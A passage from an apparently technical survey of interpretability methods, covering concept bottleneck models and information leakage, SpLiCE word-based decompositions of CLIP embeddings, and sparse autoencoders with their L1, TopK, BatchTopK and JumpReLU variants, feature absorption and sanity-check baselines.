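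Their own model, VLG-CBM, learns its concepts from Grounding DINO, a network that locates objects in an image from a text description. The concept layer learns to predict whether this detector found each concept in the image. On bird photographs with existing concept labels, the detector found about 97% of the concepts present, but about 28% of its detections were wrong. They compared VLG-CBM with the label-free model and with random concepts, all at an NEC of 5:

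| Data and original network | Random concepts | Label-free model | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.55% | 84.05% | 88.55% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.52% | 56.52% | 65.73% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.04% | 52.88% | 59.74% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.49% | 60.30% | 73.15% |
| 200 bird species, CLIP | 25.37% | 31.35% | 60.38% |
| 200 bird species, ResNet-18 | 68.91% | 53.51% | 75.79% |

Limiting the number of concepts per class reduces leakage but does not remove it. Random concepts come close to the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each class can use many of them. With the limit, they still reach 67.55%, where guessing would give 10%, partly because the elastic net can choose the most useful of 1,024 random concepts for each class. In the last row, random concepts do better than the label-free model. The ResNet-18 in that row had already learned to classify these birds, which probably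 explains why so few random mixtures of its features can separate the species.

Like Wong and colleagues, Srivastava and colleagues tested whether a model's largest weights are enough to explain it. They kept only the five largest weights for each class in models that classify the 200 bird species. This changed 49.21% of the label-free model's predictions when its NEC had not been limited beforehand, but only 0.12% of VLG-CBM's. The small change for VLG-CBM follows almost directly from training it at an NEC of 5. The label-free result shows that five concepts picked from a longer list can give a badly incomplete account of a model.

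### Is leakage always harmful?

NEC counts how many concepts a class uses, but doesn't measure what information each concept score carries. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each concept, they calculate

(information in the score about the class − information in the true concept about the class) / total uncertainty about the class

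and set negative results to zero. Suppose two classes are equally common, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. If the true concept provides 0.3 bits about the class and the score provides 0.7, the leakage is 0.4. A similar measure captures what a concept's score reveals about other concepts.

Leakage may not show up in ordinary accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on synthetic images of three-dimensional shapes, and both had perfect accuracy on the concepts and the classes. They then replaced the predicted concept scores with the true values, a step called an intervention. One model's accuracy remained perfect, but the other's fell to about 33% because its last layer relied on extra information in the predicted scores.

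One of their examples is a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts such as tumour grade, which describes how aggressive a local biopsy looks. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so training may encode this in the tumour grade score. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the model's information about the spread. In their experiments, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons when concepts needed for the task were missing, and in seven of nine when the last layer was linear but the true relation was not. A linear last layer is easier to read, but it may encourage leakage. They conclude that a task is unsuitable for a concept-based model if the concepts are insufficient and no more are available.

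*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) objects that concept sets are almost always incomplete in practice, so this rule would exclude most real tasks. On this view, leakage can be benign if it supplies the information about the class that the named concepts lack, and if each concept keeps its own separate component, so that correcting the concept leaves the other information intact. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss term that penalises wrong class predictions when every concept has its true value.

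The main experiment used only 22 of the 112 concepts for the bird photographs. A model without leakage classified 47.61% of the birds correctly. A model with the same 22 concepts, 500 extra unnamed units and the new loss term reached 73.31%. It predicted the concepts about as well as the model without leakage, and its accuracy improved when the true concept values replaced the predicted ones. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five concepts with the largest weights for each species. Two models without leakage that differed only in their random seed shared 4.45.

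These results show that interventions can be useful despite leakage. They are weaker evidence that the explanation is adequate, because the 500 unnamed units are the main difference between the models and probably account for most of the 26-point gain in accuracy. The overlap between the largest weights doesn't show how much those weights contribute to a decision. In Wong and colleagues' film-review model, the other weights could supply almost everything that the dense layer's five largest weights contributed. Parisini and colleagues also warn that good performance under interventions does not rule out leakage, and that in some architectures models with more leakage respond better to interventions.

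The disagreement is partly about what a concept model should provide. Parisini and colleagues call a model interpretable only if its output can be traced entirely to its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a partial explanation of an accurate model is more useful than an inaccurate model, and that when concepts are missing, even models without leakage can't fully explain their predictions. That last claim seems too strong, because if a model computes its prediction only from yes-or-no concepts, they explain the prediction completely, even if it is wrong. A complete explanation may be worth a loss of accuracy to a doctor who has to check the reasons for a recommendation, but probably not to someone sorting bird photographs.

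### Rebuilding CLIP embeddings from words

The concept models above serve a fixed set of classes. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, instead describe CLIP's image embeddings in words without choosing a task first. Their vocabulary contains 10,000 common single words and 5,000 common two-word phrases from the captions of a large image collection. CLIP turns each term into an embedding, and these embeddings form the columns of a matrix C. For an image embedding z, SpLiCE finds the weights w that minimise

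‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ × (sum of the weights)

with no weight below zero. The sum of the weights is then the same as the sum of their absolute values, so this is a lasso problem with non-negative coefficients. The result is typically a list of 5 to 20 terms per image.

An embedding has only 512 numbers, so many different combinations of 15,000 terms could rebuild it, and the penalty picks a sparse one. Bhalla and colleagues exclude negative weights because a term like "tiger" has no obvious opposite, which makes a negative weight hard to interpret. Allowing negative weights made the reconstruction slightly more accurate, but the chosen terms matched human captions less well.

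They list four conditions that together guarantee a sparse description of this kind:

- Each image or text involves only a few concepts.
- CLIP's embeddings depend on these concepts and not on incidental details, such as lighting or the choice between synonyms.
- The embeddings are linear in the concepts, so the embedding of a combination is a weighted sum.
- An image and a text with the same concepts get the same embedding.

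Bhalla and colleagues do not claim that the conditions hold exactly. To test linearity, they placed two ImageNet pictures in opposite corners of a blank image and tried to reconstruct the combined image's embedding as a weighted sum of the two pictures' embeddings. The best weights were close to one-half each, as linearity would suggest, but the cosine similarity between the reconstructed and actual embeddings was only 0.76. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The last condition fails because CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in separate regions. SpLiCE corrects for this by subtracting the average image embedding from each image embedding and the average vocabulary embedding from each term's embedding.

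SpLiCE's reconstructions perform well in zero-shot classification, where CLIP assigns an image to the class whose description has the most similar embedding, without any training on those classes. On photographs of celebrities, CLIP's own embeddings were 98% accurate for gender and 91% accurate for whether the person wore glasses, compared with 97% and 88% for the reconstructions. But the reconstructions had low cosine similarity to the original embeddings, often no higher than that of reconstructions built from 15,000 random directions.

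Both results are possible because classification depends on only some of the directions in an embedding. Suppose an image has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), and the descriptions of two classes have the embeddings (1, 0) and (−1, 0). If the image's reconstructed embedding is (1, 0), its cosine similarity to the original is only 0.6, but the classifier still chooses the first class.

Bhalla and colleagues believe that the missing part is mostly incidental detail, which would violate their second condition. Their ImageNet results suggest that some of it is meaningful. Many ImageNet classes are animals that are hard to describe in one or two words, such as the red-breasted merganser, and adding the class names to the vocabulary improved accuracy significantly. Good zero-shot accuracy therefore shows that a description keeps the information needed to tell one set of classes apart, but other meaningful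 content may be missing.

The descriptions can still reveal patterns that people can check in the images. In CIFAR-100, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common terms for the class "woman", while the only clothing terms among the top 50 for "man" were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". Bhalla and colleagues looked through the images and found that at least 70 of the 600 images in the class "woman" showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed.

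Users can also edit the descriptions. When Bhalla and colleagues removed the terms for glasses from the descriptions of celebrity photographs, zero-shot accuracy for glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy for gender fell only from 97% to 96%. The edit changed the reconstructed embeddings, so the result shows that those terms carried much of the information about glasses in these embeddings. CLIP itself may represent glasses differently.

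## Why did sparse autoencoders begin with an L1 penalty, and why have many dropped it?

SpLiCE describes an embedding with words from a vocabulary people chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own dictionary from a network's activations, and people work out afterwards what each direction in it responds to. Early SAEs kept their codes sparse with an L1 penalty, an approach that goes back to vision research.

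### Sparse coding

In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field published *Emergence of Simple-Cell Receptive Field Properties by Learning a Sparse Code for Natural Images*. Their model rebuilt small patches of nature photographs as weighted sums of learned patterns. Training minimised

squared reconstruction error + λ × sparsity cost of the weights

and the sum of absolute values was one of the costs they tried. The learned patterns looked like short edges, each with its own position, orientation and width. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond to much the same patterns. Nothing in the training mentioned edges, but most small patches of a natural scene contain only a few, so a dictionary of edges can rebuild them with few non-zero weights.

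With an L1 penalty and a fixed dictionary of patterns, finding the weights for one patch is a lasso problem in which the pixels are the observations and the patterns are the variables. Sparse coding also adjusts the patterns to lower the total loss over all the patches.

### Superposition

Single units in a language model are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One possible cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction, with the directions overlapping.

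Suppose three features share two dimensions, and their directions have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, we take the dot product of the activation vector with the feature's direction and replace a negative result with zero. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two are active, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both are too low. If all three are equally active, they cancel and the network stores nothing. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once.

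Even an analyst who knows the three directions has to find three unknown strengths from two numbers. The vector (0.5, 0.87) equals d₁ + d₂, but it also equals 2d₁ + 2d₂ + d₃. An L1 penalty selects the first answer over the second because its strengths sum to 2 instead of 5. Any overcomplete dictionary, meaning one with more directions than dimensions, needs some rule for choosing between such answers. If superposition is real, sparsity is a natural rule because the network itself depends on sparsity.

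Bricken and colleagues first tried to avoid the problem by training networks with sparse activations, sometimes with only one neuron active at a time. The neurons still responded to unrelated things. To see why, suppose a network has one on-off neuron, and the text contains one of four equally likely features, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires for one feature, the network predicts that word with certainty and otherwise assigns equal probability to the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the network always assigns equal probability to two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the ambiguous neuron. An SAE leaves the network unchanged and minimises squared error, which does not necessarily favour ambiguity in this way.

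### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

For an activation vector x, an SAE with M latents computes a code f and a reconstruction x̂:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W_enc and W_dec are matrices of weights, b_enc and b_dec are lists of constants, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

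As in SpLiCE, no activation is negative, so the second term is an L1 penalty.

The penalty in this loss can be reduced without making the code any sparser. If we halve every activation and double the length of every column of W_dec, the reconstruction and the number of zeros in the code stay the same, but the penalty halves. Repeating this makes the penalty as small as we like. Most L1 SAEs therefore fix the length of each column at 1. Another solution is to multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its column, so that rescaling doesn't change the penalty.

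Sparse coding solves an optimisation problem for every input, whereas an SAE computes its code in one pass. Bricken and colleagues preferred the SAE partly because it scales to billions of activation vectors. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the network cannot access, since the network's layers are about as simple as the SAE's encoder.

### First results on language models

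In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues trained SAEs on two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They mainly studied the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds to. To score a latent, they showed GPT-4 five text fragments that strongly activated the latent and asked for a description. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's activation on each token (a word or part of a word) of ten other fragments, half strongly activating and half random. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

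In the early layers, the latents scored well above individual units, random directions and the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last layer. Individual scores varied widely. The first five latents of one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the penalty itself mattered. They took sentences in which the model has to predict a name, and copied in latent activations from a version of the sentence with a different name. They could change the prediction by copying fewer latents with a sparse dictionary than with PCA directions or a dictionary trained without the penalty (λ = 0). But the reconstructions lost a lot of information. When they replaced one layer's activations in Pythia-70M with reconstructions, perplexity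 rose from 25 to 40, which means the model became about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens instead of 25.

Bricken and colleagues trained their SAE on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer model and decomposed the model's 512 neurons into 4,096 latents. One member of the team rated a small sample of 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The ratings covered weak as well as strong activations, because a neuron that responds to many things can seem to respond to only one if you look only at its strongest activations. The median rating was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

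One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the latent. Arabic script accounts for 98% of the tokens with activations above 5, but only 25% of those with the weakest activations. Together, the 4,096 latents recovered 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions, meaning that replacing the layer's output with the SAE's reconstructions increased the loss by 21% as much as deleting the output did. With 131,072 latents, the SAE recovered 94.5%.

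### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty makes activations too small, just as it does with lasso coefficients. Suppose one latent has a direction of length 1, and the best reconstruction would give it an activation of a. The SAE instead minimises

(a − f)² + λf

The solution is again soft thresholding. The shift is λ/2 because the squared error is not halved here, so f = a − λ/2, or zero if a is below λ/2. With λ = 1, an activation that should be 4 becomes 3.5, one that should be 1 becomes 0.5, and one that should be 0.4 becomes 0.

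One remedy is to correct the sizes after training, as the relaxed lasso does when it refits the selected variables. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on a one-layer model by freezing the directions of a trained L1 SAE and learning a new scale and shift for each latent. The correction removed the shrinkage but explained only a small part of their own design's improvement. This suggests that the L1 penalty had also led the SAE to learn worse directions, which rescaling cannot fix.

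### Four replacements

The four main replacements all let the SAE decide which latents are active without shrinking the ones it keeps. Suppose four latents have perpendicular directions, and their activations before any penalty or selection are 4.0, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.4:

| SAE | What keeps the code sparse | Example setting | Resulting code |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Penalty on the sum of activations | λ = 1 | 3.5, 0.7, 0.1, 0 |
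| Gated | L1 penalty on a separate gate | Gate opens above 0.5 | 4.0, 1.2, 0.6, 0 |
| TopK | Fixed number of latents per input | k = 2 | 4.0, 1.2, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK | Fixed average number per input | k = 2, batch of two inputs | 4.0, 1.2, 0.6, 0 |
| JumpReLU | Penalty on the number of active latents | Threshold of 0.5 | 4.0, 1.2, 0.6, 0 |

Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced Gated SAEs, which compute a gate and a magnitude for each latent. The gate determines whether the latent is active, and the magnitude sets its activation if it is. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer shrinks the activations used in the reconstruction.

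The gate is hard to train because an on-off switch has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the reconstruction error provides no gradient for adjusting it. If only the penalty acted on the gates, they would tend to close. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore add a loss term that penalises error when x is reconstructed from the positive gate signals alone, using a frozen copy of the decoder. Shrinkage still occurs in this second reconstruction, but freezing the copy prevents it from distorting the dictionary.

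Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated and L1 SAEs on language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Gated SAEs take up to 50% more computation to train, so the L1 SAEs were given 50% more latents. Gated SAEs reconstructed better for a given number of active latents at every site tested, and at many sites they needed only half as many active latents to preserve the model's predictions equally well. Some of this advantage may come from the many weakly active latents in L1 SAEs, which raise the count but contribute little. They acknowledge that pruning these latents might narrow the gap.

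The improvement in reconstruction did not clearly make the latents easier to understand. Human raters gave 342 latents from both types of SAE a score of 0, 1 or 2. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26.

**TopK SAEs** keep the k largest activations for each input and set the rest to zero. Training minimises only the reconstruction error, and the analyst chooses k directly instead of searching for a λ that produces the desired count. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, chose TopK for a study of a reasoning model to avoid shrinkage. They add that TopK greatly reduces the number of dead latents, which never activate. Dead latents were a serious problem for Cunningham and colleagues when they trained L1 SAEs on a model's neurons instead of its residual stream. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons,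 fewer than half of the latents might be active enough to score.

With a fixed count, a full stop gets as many active latents as a difficult technical term. **BatchTopK** instead keeps the nk largest activations across a batch of n inputs. In the table, the second input has activations of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The four largest in the batch are 4.0, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.5, so the first input gets three active latents and the second gets one. Outside training, the SAE uses a fixed threshold so that an input's code doesn't depend on the other inputs in the batch.

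**JumpReLU SAEs** learn a threshold for each latent, leave activations above it unchanged, and set the rest to zero. The penalty is λ times the number of active latents, the L0 count that L1 originally stood in for. This count does not change when a threshold moves slightly, so training has to use an approximate slope, which depends on an extra setting, the bandwidth. He, Wang and colleagues chose JumpReLU for *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) because earlier work had found it slightly better than Gated and TopK SAEs at balancing sparsity and reconstruction.

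### Rare latents under TopK

Improving reconstruction can make latents less reliable. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured latents' sensitivity, the probability that a latent active on a text stays active when the text is paraphrased. They trained TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, using three random seeds for each combination of three dictionary sizes and three values of k. They looked separately at rare latents, those active on 0.5% to 5% of the activation vectors.

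The average sensitivity of rare latents fell from 64.5% at k = 32 to 59.1% at k = 64 and 49.7% at k = 128. Changing the dictionary size changed it by less than two percentage points. In the largest dictionary, reconstruction error fell from 1.35 to 0.89 as k rose. An analyst who chose k by reconstruction alone would pick 128, where rare latents were least sensitive.

The cause seems to be that many activation scores fall close to the cut-off. The lowest selected score was within 0.01 of the highest unselected score for about 10% of inputs when k was 32, and for 54% when k was 128. When scores are that close, a small change in wording can reorder them. In the largest dictionary with k at 128, the active latents closest to the cut-off dropped out of the selection after paraphrasing 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

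Huang and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a loss term. On a paraphrase, this term keeps the latents that were active on the original text ranked above their closest competitors. It raised the sensitivity of rare latents by 8.83 percentage points on new texts, while reconstruction changed little. But perfect sensitivity would not always be desirable, because a latent that detects a particular word should switch off when a paraphrase removes that word.

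These experiments are about TopK, so they do not show that an L1 SAE would keep rare latents more reliably. But shrinkage makes a latent fade out gradually near the threshold, as it does with lasso coefficients. With a JumpReLU threshold of 0.5, an activation that falls from 0.51 to 0.49 becomes zero, so a tiny change in the input can remove a sizeable term from the reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that such jumps also cause problems for methods that attribute a model's output to latents by taking small steps between two inputs.

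### When L1 makes shared features look exclusive

Shrinkage can also lead researchers to a false conclusion about what training has added to a model. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied crosscoders, which are SAEs that reconstruct the activations of two models from one shared code. They compared the base Gemma 2 2B with its chat-tuned version. Each latent has one activation f but two directions, d_base and d_chat. If d_base is close to zero, the latent contributes almost nothing to the base model's reconstruction. Earlier work had taken this as a sign that fine-tuning introduced the concept the latent represents.

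The lengths cannot be fixed at 1 here, because they are what the analyst wants to compare. The L1 crosscoder therefore includes them in the penalty:

λ × sum over latents of f × (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

This penalty can make a latent look exclusive to one model in two ways. Minder and colleagues call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a latent has f = 1 whenever its concept is present, and the best reconstruction needs a length of 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. With λ = 1, the same calculation as above reduces the lengths to 0.5 and 0. The base model represents the concept at 40% of the chat model's strength, but the crosscoder shows it as absent.

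The second way, latent decoupling, can occur even when the concept is equally strong in both models. One shared latent with f = 1 and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 2λ. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with f = 1 and one direction of length 1, have the same total penalty and give the same reconstruction, so L1 doesn't favour the correct description, in which the models share a concept, over the false one, in which each has its own. A limit on the number of active latents does favour the shared latent, because it counts as one active latent instead of two.

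To check how often this happens, Minder and colleagues calculated how much of each chat-only latent's chat direction would best explain the base model's activations. This amount should be close to zero if the latent is truly exclusive to the chat model. They calculated it separately for the part of the base activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct, where complete shrinkage leaves the missing concept, and for the part it had reconstructed, where latent decoupling leaves the concept represented by other latents.

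They trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder, both with an average of 100 active latents. The L1 version produced 3,176 chat-only latents, but most showed at least one of the two problems. Some even had a base-only partner pointing in exactly the same direction. The BatchTopK version labelled fewer latents as chat-only, but almost none showed either problem, and more of them were truly specific to the chat model. These included latents for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

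The two crosscoders had the same average sparsity, so the usual L0 figure would not have revealed the difference. The error is also more serious than a slightly inaccurate activation, because someone looking for behaviour introduced by fine-tuning could spend time on thousands of concepts that the base model already had.

### Where L1 remains

Recent work often defines SAEs with an L1 loss but trains them without one. He and colleagues include the L1 loss in their general definition, but train SAEs for three Qwen3 language models using JumpReLU with an L0 penalty and a target of 80 or 160 active latents. Cheng and colleagues also give the L1 definition but use TopK, and say the field has moved from L1 to enforcing sparsity directly. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, leave out L1 and define an SAE by a limit on its L0, which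 TopK, BatchTopK or JumpReLU can enforce.

These examples show a clear shift away from L1, but not how common L1 training still is. Gated SAEs still apply an L1 penalty to the gate, and many published findings, including those of Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues, come from dictionaries trained with L1. Shrinkage does not undermine a finding about which texts strongly activate a latent, because strong activations stay strong after a constant is subtracted. It matters more for findings that depend on exact activation sizes or on a weak latent being absent.

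## Are sparse features the ones the network uses?

An SAE's latents may not be the features the network uses, even if a few of them reconstruct each activation vector accurately. Researchers often assume they are, reasoning that if the latents pointed in directions the network doesn't compute with, the SAE would need more of them or leave larger errors. But the lasso can predict well with the wrong variables, and an SAE's task is harder because it has to find the dictionary as well as the code. Researchers also can't check the dictionary against a language model's true features, because nobody knows what those are.

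*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, training on reconstruction cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions. The data contain only their sum, and many pairs of directions have the same sum.

### Feature absorption

A more common case is a specific feature that never occurs without a general one. The word "short", for instance, always has S as its first letter. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) shows that an SAE tends to merge the general feature into the latent for the specific one.

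Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation vector for "sun" contains p, and the one for "short" contains p + c. (We can ignore the feature for the word "sun" itself.) An SAE could have latents along p and c, or along p and p + c. Both dictionaries rebuild both words perfectly, but their L1 penalties differ:

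| Word | Latents along p and c | Latents along p and p + c |
|---|---|---|
| "sun" | 1 | 1 |
| "short" | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1.41 |

The penalty is 1.41 because a single latent along p + c can represent the whole vector, which has that length. No input contains c alone, so the SAE can reconstruct the inputs just as well without a latent for c. Replacing the L1 penalty with a limit on the number of active latents does not solve the problem, because that number also falls for "short", from two to one. The latent along p still points in exactly the right direction, but it does not activate on "short".

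Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with an L1 SAE on synthetic data with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made a specific feature, active on 5% of inputs, occur only alongside a general one, active on 25%. The latent for the general feature stopped responding whenever the specific feature was present. The average penalty for the two features is 0.30 with the correct dictionary and 0.27 with the merged one.

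They then looked for latents that detect the first letter of a token in Gemma 2 2B, using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. One latent seemed to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of a detector's activations that are correct with the share of cases it catches, and 1 is perfect.) This latent was not active on "short", but a latent for that word was.

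The "short" latent pointed only slightly along the S direction, about a fifth as much as the main latent. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. To test whether the model relied on this contribution, Chanin and colleagues set latents to zero and measured how much the model's preference for the correct letter fell. Zeroing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. After they removed the S direction from that latent, zeroing it had no significant effect.

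Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing an SAE's size or sparsity did not eliminate it. This matters most to someone who wants a latent to detect every case of, say, deceptive behaviour. The examples that activate the latent may all fit its label, so looking at them will not reveal the cases it misses.

### Too few active latents

The penalty strength, or k in a TopK SAE, determines how many latents are active on an average input. Researchers usually treat this number as a free choice that trades sparsity against reconstruction accuracy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that the number has a correct value, and that an SAE with fewer active latents than the network has active features learns the wrong directions.

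Suppose an SAE has no separate latent for feature A. A has strength 1 when active, and it is active on 40% of inputs, so the SAE's constant term adds 0.4 of A to every reconstruction. Suppose also that A is active on 70% of the inputs that contain feature B. On those inputs, the average squared error along A is 0.30. If B's latent also adds 0.3 of A, the error falls to 0.21. If A were active on only 10% of the inputs with B, B's latent would lower the error by subtracting 0.3 of A. B's latent therefore includes some of A, with a sign and size that depend on how the two features correlate.

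Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found this pattern in synthetic data with five features, two of them active on average. An SAE with an average of two active latents learned all five features correctly. They then started another SAE from the correct dictionary but allowed it an average of only 1.8 active latents. Training moved it away from that dictionary, and four of its latents picked up part of the fifth feature, with the same sign as the correlation between the features. They suggest that a latent for French poetry might acquire a meaningless negative Harry Potter component in this way.

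In a larger test, 11 of 50 features were active on average. With a limit of five active latents, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary had an error of 4.88. Comparing SAEs by reconstruction at equal sparsity, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues did for Gated and L1 SAEs, could therefore favour the wrong dictionary. The five-latent limit caused every latent to mix features. Allowing 18 active latents also caused mixing, but many latents remained correct.

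These features were all at right angles to each other. A real network may not have a single correct number of active features, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated one for Gemma 2 2B from how much the latents' directions overlap. Their estimate matched the sparsity at which a few latents best detected known concepts. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too few active latents.

### Recovering 3,200 known features

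SAEs can also fail when the number of active latents is right. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 random directions, with an average of 20 active per vector. They tested four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which learns nested dictionaries of increasing size.

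When all the features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, had latents with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only three of the 3,200 features. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the features. Korznikov and colleagues think its strict limit on active latents for every input made training less likely to settle on another solution.

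In a more realistic version, the most frequent feature appeared in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. In this set-up, the most frequent 7–9% of features account for 50–60% of all feature activations, and the most frequent 43% for about 99%. An SAE can therefore explain much of the variance without finding the rare features, which may be the ones a researcher is looking for.

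The features in these data occurred independently. On a separate synthetic benchmark with more realistic correlations, TopK again did best. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between a true feature and the closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.32 for BatchTopK. With 100 active latents, the similarities rose to 0.83 and 0.49.

### Partly random baselines

For a real language model, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions in which they kept part of the SAE random:

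- In the first, the decoder's directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder and the constants learn.
- In the second, the decoder can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- In the third, the encoder's weights stay random, so training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.

They trained them on 500 million tokens of activations from Gemma 2 2B. For probing, they tried to detect concepts such as a person's profession from one or five latents. For editing, they replaced some of the latent activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", and checked whether the model now placed Paris in Japan but still had its people speak French. These are the results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents:

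| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

They also used language models to test interpretability, much as Cunningham and colleagues did, but their score was the share of texts for which the prediction was right. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90, and the SAE whose decoder stayed near its random initial values scored 0.88.

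In their summary, Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results by saying that the baselines match trained SAEs. They cite baseline scores of 0.87 (slightly below the 0.88 above) against 0.90 for the SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But the probing and editing scores come from different baselines, and the random decoder that scored 0.69 on probing scored only 0.55 on editing. Across several designs, layers and models, the trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing, 20 of 30 for editing, and all 30 for explained variance.

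The baselines can also learn more than their names suggest. A direction that must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start can still reach 0.6 with a true feature at right angles to that start. With a random decoder, the encoder can still learn when each latent should be active. But when Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowers the possible similarity to such a feature from 0.6 to about 0.3, the editing score fell only to 0.68.

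The random encoder result is the clearest reason for caution about interpretability scores. Chance determines which texts activate each latent most strongly, yet about 30% of the latents still scored above 0.7. A random direction will by chance be closest to some group of similar texts, and a high threshold then removes everything else. A latent with a clear description is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has discovered something. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations rather than a verdict against SAEs.

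### Random networks and simple probes

Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. A transformer with random weights has learned nothing about language, so if interpretability scores measured learned features, they should be much lower for it than for a trained model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that the scores do not separate trained models from random ones. One likely reason is that even a random network gives different words different vectors, so its activations preserve the structure of the text. A latent for a particular word can therefore correctly describe the activations without showing that training created a feature for that word.

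Researchers also compare SAEs with linear probes, which are classifiers trained on the original activations with labelled examples. In sparse probing, the classifier uses only a few latents. If an SAE has isolated a concept, one or a few latents should detect it about as well as an ordinary probe. Chanin and colleagues chose the latents by fitting a logistic regression with an L1 penalty and keeping those with the largest weights. In the first-letter task, no Gemma Scope SAE had latents that performed as well as the ordinary probes.

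A larger test of this kind, based on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), covers 113 datasets. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran it on a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents and found an average accuracy of 76.3% with one latent and 80.0% with five. Chanin lists the original study among those that cast doubt on SAEs by comparing them with supervised baselines.

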